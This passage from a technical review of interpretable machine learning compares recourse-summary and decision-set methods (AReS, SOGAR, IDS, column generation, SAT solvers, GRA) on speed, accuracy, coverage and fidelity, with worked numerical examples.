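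In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of only 17% for AReS on the income data. Their benchmark is even less informative about the two-level form, because they describe AReS as seeking one fixed change for everyone, which leaves out the subgroups.

*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) compared AReS with newer methods on four datasets, using three models for each. AReS exceeded the one-hour limit in five of the 12 cases. In the other seven, its advice failed for between 13% and 97% of people. The paper's own method, SOGAR, finished in all 12 and failed for at most 34% of people. SOGAR considers every combination of up to three feature changes, instead of mining frequent ones, and assigns them with a small decision tree.

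### Comparing groups depends on the candidates

Comparing recourse between groups is the clearest known use of the two-level form, because the user's question determines the headings and recourse costs share a common scale. But naming a feature only filters the descriptors already mined. If foreign workers make up 5% of applicants and the minimum frequency is 30%, the descriptor "foreign worker = yes" is not mined, and naming the feature cannot add it.

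Supplying the descriptor by hand only partly solves the problem, because AReS mines the inner conditions from the whole population. If a condition must hold for at least 5% of the population to enter the pool, one that only foreign workers meet would qualify only if all of them met it. The pool could therefore include the easiest recourse for local workers but not the easiest for foreign workers, and the summary would then exaggerate the difference between the groups. Mining conditions separately within each group would avoid this.

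A single summary can also understate a difference between groups. Chatzis and colleagues examined an income model that gave the unfavourable label to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. SOGAR produced 4,142 summaries, each the best available for some balance between cost and failures. For each sex, the researchers added the average cost, measured as the share of the population overtaken, to the failure rate. The total was higher for women in 96.4% of the summaries, by 0.093 on average, but the gap was smallest where either costs or failures were very low. An auditor who saw only a summary with almost no failures would therefore underestimate how much harder recourse was for women.

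## Independent tests of decision set learning and later methods, 2018 to 2026

Ley and colleagues found that AReS searches slowly, a problem other researchers had already found in IDS by 2022. When those researchers tested IDS on public datasets, their results for speed, accuracy and coverage were mostly worse than the 2016 experiments would suggest.

### A search that stalls at a thousand rules

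For *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei could not run the code released by Lakkaraju and colleagues in a practical time with more than 1,000 candidate rules. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2023) reports the same limit. Part of the running time comes from the overlap terms, which compare rules in pairs. A thousand candidates form 499,500 pairs, and the released code did not store the overlaps it had already calculated.

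Filip and Kliegr's version, PyIDS, stores them. It also adds a function for labelling new cases, which the released code lacked. To check PyIDS, they ran it and the released code on passenger records from the Titanic and got the same decision set from both. Both runs used the deterministic local search, so the comparison did not test Smooth Local Search.

On a dataset of 150 iris flowers, PyIDS was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original IDS implementation, and adding cases did not slow it down. It still took about four seconds with 35 candidate rules. According to Zhang and Gionis, the computation IDS requires grows with the square of the number of candidates. At that rate, PyIDS would need about 54 minutes for 1,000 candidates and 90 hours for 10,000. Tuning the seven weights requires repeating the search many times.

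Filip and Kliegr also tried public datasets about as large as those from 2016, but both programs required too much computation, which they note is hard to reconcile with the 2016 experiments. Lakkaraju and colleagues may have used a small pool of candidates or a faster program than the one they released, but outsiders cannot check either explanation without the original data.

### Accuracy on public datasets

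Four groups have published accuracy figures for IDS, each with different candidates and weights.

| Test | Program | Candidate rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* | released code | fewer than 900 | precision and recall 1, overlap 0.5, classes 0, size and length varied |
| Zhang and Gionis | released code | at most hundreds | tuned between 0 and 1,000 |
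| *QCBA* | PyIDS | 50 | all 1 |
| Antony and colleagues | released code | 160 to 1,530 | between 1 and 500 |

Dash and colleagues could test IDS on only seven of their 15 datasets. The next table compares IDS with their own method, column generation, which is explained later in this section. Size is the number of rules plus the number of predicates.

| Data | IDS accuracy | IDS size | Column generation accuracy | Column generation size |
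|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 65.2% | 11.2 | 98.8% | 27.8 |
| Liver patients | 71.5% | 2.0 | 69.6% | 10.9 |
| Liver disorders | 51.0% | 0.0 | 59.7% | 5.2 |
| Diabetes | 68.4% | 6.0 | 74.1% | 4.5 |
| Blood donation | 76.2% | 2.0 | 77.9% | 5.6 |
| Breast cancer | 85.1% | 15.2 | 94.0% | 13.9 |
| Gamma rays | 72.0% | 10.0 | 85.3% | 93.0 |

IDS won only on the liver patient data, where its single rule did not improve accuracy, since two other methods in the same test returned no rules and had exactly the same accuracy. The same happened with the blood donation data. On the gamma-ray data, those two methods reached 80% accuracy with sets about as small as the one from IDS, so small size does not explain the weak results of IDS.

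Dash and colleagues chose the size and length weights for IDS after seeing the test results, which favoured IDS. But they also raised Apriori's minimum frequency to 5%, and they suspect that the released IDS code handles numerical features badly. The code is designed for intervals, while the other methods used thresholds. If a feature is cut at its deciles, a single threshold can cover the top 70% of cases, but covering them with intervals takes seven rules. A rule that combines two intervals from unrelated features would cover about 1% of cases, too few to meet the 5% minimum. This could explain much of the gap on the banknotes, where every feature is numerical.

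Zhang and Gionis tuned all seven of IDS's weights and still got poor results. They measured balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that a method labels correctly. On 2,126 fetal heart recordings in three classes, IDS scored 0.33, no better than guessing. Its three rules had one predicate each and overlapped on 1,377 recordings, although one aim of IDS is to avoid overlap. On the two largest of the five datasets, IDS produced no result. A pool of a few hundred frequent itemsets, most of them very short, may not have contained better rules.

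In *QCBA*, Kliegr gave IDS the smallest pool, only the 50 candidate rules that were most often right about the cases they covered. IDS averaged 60% accuracy, compared with 81% for CBA on the same data, but CBA could choose from up to 50,000 candidates. One dataset contains images of the 26 letters of the alphabet, so 50 candidates amount to fewer than two per letter. The low accuracy therefore reflects the small pool more than the IDS objective.

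Kliegr's refinement steps partly fixed the problem. They remove unnecessary predicates from rules, trim intervals at edges where the rule is wrong, and widen intervals where this does not make the rule less precise. They then delete redundant rules. The average IDS model shrank from 31.9 predicates to 6.9. Accuracy improved on 17 of the 22 datasets and fell on two.

The result is an ordered list, so a reader again has to consider the earlier rules. Kliegr regards the output of IDS as a list too, since breaking ties by F1 score amounts to reading the rules in order of that score. The final refinement step deletes rules that give the same label as the default, if deleting them causes no errors in the training data. This step reduced the average model from 7.1 rules to five and left accuracy at 64%, but fewer of the shorter model's labels come with a reason.

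### Why coverage was 35% instead of 87%

Antony and colleagues measured the share of test cases that the rules cover. Across 12 datasets, IDS covered 35% on average, ranging from 6% for census records on income to 89% for a dataset on dementia. In the 2016 medical experiment, it had covered 87%.

Antony and colleagues took their candidate rules from boosted decision trees, turning each path through a tree into a rule, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues had mined frequent itemsets in 2016. Antony and colleagues' own method, GRA (described below), chose from the same pools as IDS and covered 97% of cases with about seven rules, one fewer than IDS used. The pools therefore contained rules that could cover nearly all cases, but IDS did not select them.

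The weights are a more likely cause. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues discarded every setting that left more than 15% of cases uncovered. Antony and colleagues chose weights between 1 and 500 and mention no such condition. With a weight of 500 on precision and 1 on recall, a rule that correctly labelled 499 new cases and mislabelled one would gain 499 points and lose 500, lowering the score.

The dementia result supports this explanation. That dataset has 145,028 records, about as many as the 2016 medical dataset, and IDS covered a slightly larger share of it. When Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned IDS to approximate a neural network, it left at most 5% of people without a rule. So IDS can reach high coverage, but a user who does not check coverage may get a decision set that covers very little of the data.

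Accuracy does not show how few cases the rules cover. IDS averaged 82% accuracy in Antony and colleagues' test, only three points below GRA. On a bank marketing dataset, it was 89% accurate although its rules covered only 10% of customers. Even if the rules were right for all of those customers, the default label must have been right for about 88% of the rest.

### How a default label can make fidelity look high

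The same thing can happen when a decision set approximates a black-box model. Suppose a lender's model approves 850 of 1,000 applicants and rejects 150. An analyst fits a narrow decision set with two rules and the default label "approve":

- The rejection rule covers 60 applicants, of whom the model rejects 57.
- The approval rule covers 40 applicants, of whom the model approves 38.

The other 900 applicants satisfy no rule. The model approves 809 of them, so the default matches the model on those 809. A second analyst fits a broad set, whose rules cover 950 applicants and match the model on 860 of them.

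| | No rules | Narrow set | Broad set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants covered | 0 | 100 | 950 |
| Covered, label matches the model | 0 | 95 | 860 |
| Not covered, default matches the model | 850 | 809 | 44 |
| Fidelity | 85.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The two sets have the same fidelity, but the narrow set gives a reason and the right label for only 95 applicants. It is least useful to rejected applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation. Of the 150 rejected applicants, 91 satisfy no rule and get the label "approve" by default, and two more get it from the approval rule.

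Burger distinguishes fidelity, which needs no reference, from a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference predictor. Always predicting the default label gives 85% fidelity, and both sets reach 90.4%, closing 36% of the gap to 100%. By this measure the result is modest, but the two sets score the same, and only coverage distinguishes the narrow set from the broad one.

A stricter count combines the two. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) measures accuracy by counting a case as an error if no rule covers it or if any rule that covers it has the wrong label. If fidelity is measured the same way and the rules do not overlap, the narrow set scores 9.5% and the broad set 86%.

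### Column generation

Mining candidate rules beforehand causes problems in all these tests, because a large pool slows the search and a small one may lack good rules. Column generation avoids this trade-off by creating rules only when they would improve the current set.

The version in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* learns rules for one class, the positive one, and labels every other case negative. It minimises the number of positive cases that no rule covers, plus the number of rules that each negative case satisfies. A limit applies to total size. The method works as follows:

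1. Start with a few rules and allow fractional choices, such as half a rule, which makes the problem much easier to solve.
2. Solve it. The solution assigns each positive case i a price μᵢ, the amount that covering this case would save, and assigns a price λ to each unit of size.
3. Search for a new rule with a negative value of (negative cases covered) − (sum of μᵢ over positive cases covered) + λ · (1 + number of predicates).
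4. Add any such rule to the pool and return to step 2. If none exists, choose whole rules from the pool.

For example, suppose a rule with two predicates covers three negative cases and ten positive cases, each positive case is weighted 0.5, and λ is 0.4. The value is 3 − 5 + 0.4 × 3 = −0.8, so the rule enters the pool.

When the search in step 3 is exhaustive, the fractional solution also gives a lower limit on the errors of any rule set. On the blood donation data, Lawless and colleagues used this limit to certify that their result was within 0.7% of the optimum for a size limit of 15. This is far more informative than the guarantee for IDS, which even an empty set can satisfy. But on large datasets, the method relies on time limits and random samples of cases and features, so it no longer provides this certificate.

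Counting a negative case once for every rule it satisfies is a shortcut, because the case is misclassified only once however many rules it satisfies. Lawless and colleagues found that the shortcut reduced accuracy very little. On the census income data, the final selection of rules took 1.9 seconds with the shortcut and 278.5 seconds without it, and test accuracy was 82.8% both ways.

Compared with three other recent methods, column generation offered the best balance of accuracy and size on eight of 16 datasets. One of its rule sets won a 2018 competition on interpretable credit scoring run by FICO. That set has two rules with three predicates each, which concern the number of satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate and the level of revolving debt. On the competition's dataset, the method's average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 73.1% for a random forest. On other datasets, the most accurate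 sets were much larger, and those for the gamma-ray data had a size of 93. Lawless and colleagues warn that small changes in the training data can change the rules.

Yu and colleagues point out that when rules are learned for only one class, a reader has to negate every rule in the set to explain a negative label. An approximation of this kind would cover only the cases it labels positive, and the default would label the rest. Fitting a second set to the other class would help, although the two sets could then give the same case different labels.

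### Sampling rules that rarely overlap

Zhang and Gionis replace mining with random sampling. Their method picks a target-class case that no rule covers yet and a case to avoid, which either belongs to another class or is already covered by a rule. It then builds a random rule that the first case satisfies and the second does not. The method is most likely to produce rules that cover many of the target cases and few others.

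From each sample, the method adds the rule that contributes most to quality and diversity. Quality rises with the number of cases a rule labels correctly and with how much the class mix among the cases it covers differs from the mix in the whole dataset. Diversity is the sum of the distances between rules. The distance between two rules is 1 minus the number of cases that satisfy both divided by the number that satisfy at least one. In the example of ten patients at the start, five patients satisfy the smoking rule or the age rule and one satisfies both, so the distance is 0.8.

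On the fetal heart recordings, this method had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for IDS, and only about 81 recordings satisfied more than one rule. But it needed 48 rules with an average of 9.3 predicates each, almost 450 in all, which is more than most people could read as a whole. On the largest dataset, which has four classes, the method scored 0.26, barely better than guessing.

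### Exact search with SAT solvers

A SAT solver is a program that determines whether a collection of true-or-false constraints has a solution. Yu and colleagues use one to find the smallest decision set that labels every training case correctly. They measure size as the number of predicates plus one for each rule.

The solver receives a row of N empty positions, each of which can hold a predicate or a label. A label ends a rule. The constraints track which cases satisfy the current rule up to each position. They require every case that satisfies a complete rule to belong to the class given by its label, and every case to satisfy at least one rule. The method increases N from 1 until a solution exists. This first solution is the smallest set possible, which no method based on mined candidates can guarantee.

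Perfect sets are expensive to find. Yu and colleagues made 1,065 training sets from 71 datasets and allowed 30 minutes for each. When the solver searched for the rules of all classes together, it finished only 196. Searching for each class separately made the problem easier, and allowing errors made it easier still. This last version minimises

errors + ⌈λM⌉ · size,

where M is the number of training cases and λ sets the price of each predicate. With λ = 0.5 it finished 1,024 training sets, almost as many as RIPPER, a fast rule learner from 1995, which finished 1,048.

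The decision sets averaged 4.2 in size, compared with 35.1 for RIPPER. Their accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 68.1% for RIPPER, with unfinished runs counted as zero. More than 400 of the small sets consisted of a single fixed label and explained nothing. Almost 400 others had a size of three. Under the printed formula, a set of that size would incur a larger penalty than leaving every case unlabelled, so the program probably used a lower penalty for size.

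Yu and colleagues did not run IDS, but they report that a SAT method from 2018 had already outperformed it extensively. Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, made exact search more practical by splitting it into two stages. The first lists individual rules independently, and the second solves a set cover problem, choosing rules from the list so that every case has at least one. They report better results than earlier SAT methods on a wide range of public datasets.

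### Putting coverage first

Antony and colleagues aim to maximise coverage while setting limits on everything else. Their Graph Rules Algorithm (GRA) first discards candidates that are too long or too often wrong. It then picks the remaining rule that covers the most cases, removes every rule that shares more than a set proportion of its cases with the chosen one, and repeats until it reaches the maximum number of rules. A faster variant, GDY, penalises average overlap instead of limiting it for each pair.

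| Average over 12 datasets | GRA | GDY | IDS | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| Coverage | 97% | 91% | 35% | 31% |
| Number of rules | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Longest rule, in predicates | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

GRA was at least as accurate as a random forest on seven of the 12 datasets. Its high coverage comes with looser control of overlap. The experiments allowed a rule to share at least 40% of its cases with another rule, and up to 80% in some settings. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues required an average overlap of at most 0.10, although they measured it as a share of all cases. A reader of a GRA set may therefore often have to work out which of several rules takes priority.

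The published guarantee for GRA is false. Suppose the overlap limit is 10% and the set may have ten rules. One candidate rule covers 111 cases. Ten others cover 100 cases each and don't overlap with one another, but each shares 11 cases with the large rule. GRA picks the large rule first, which eliminates the other ten, and finishes with 111 cases covered. The ten smaller rules would have covered 1,000. The theorem guarantees at least 37% of the best possible coverage, but GRA reaches only 11% here. The proof is wrong because it relies on the rules of the best set still being available after GRA has removed some of them. This does not affect the measured coverage, which was above 90% on almost every dataset.

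### From classifiers to approximations

Column generation, diverse rule sets, exact search and GRA were tested only as classifiers, against true labels, in the papers that introduced them. The independent tests of IDS also used only true labels. Any of these methods could learn from a model's labels instead, but their ranking might change.

Exact search would gain an advantage if the labels came from a model instead of real outcomes. It can label every training case correctly only if identical cases always have the same label. Real outcomes often break this condition, since two patients with the same records can have different diseases. A model that always gives the same label to the same input meets it, as long as dividing the features into bins does not merge cases that the model labels differently. A perfect decision set would then match the model on every training case, although it might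 be very long and could still disagree with the model on new cases.

GRA would also adapt well. Its minimum accuracy for each rule would become a minimum fidelity, so every rule would match the model in at least, say, 90% of the training cases it covers. A global fidelity figure does not guarantee this for individual rules.

Recent work on current models uses other kinds of approximation, but the standards it proposes also apply to decision sets. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when an open language model, whose internals researchers can inspect, can stand in for a closed one. It found that neither matching predictions nor similar internal mechanisms ensure that two models give the same importance to the same parts of the input. The paper recommends testing a substitute at the level of the claim it will be used to support.

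*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets four tests for simplified accounts of neural networks that make predictions from tables. These accounts are not if-then rules. One of them, for example, relies on the average internal features of each class. To pass, an account must:

- reproduce the model's graded outputs, with r of at least 0.85;
- come within three percentage points of the model's accuracy, averaged over 49 datasets;
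- agree with the model's labels with a κ of at least 0.8, where κ is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance;
- still match the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the account names.

The lender's narrow decision set would fail the test of agreement despite its fidelity of 90.4%. It rejects 6% of applicants and the model rejects 15%, so the two would agree by chance in 0.06 × 0.15 + 0.94 × 0.85 = 80.8% of cases. Its κ is therefore (0.904 − 0.808) / (1 − 0.808) = 0.5.

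An analyst can run a version of the intervention test without access to the model's internals by shuffling every feature that the decision set does not mention. If the set includes the features the model relies on, the model's labels should hardly change. In the earlier example of two identical features, shuffling x₂ would show that the model relies on it.
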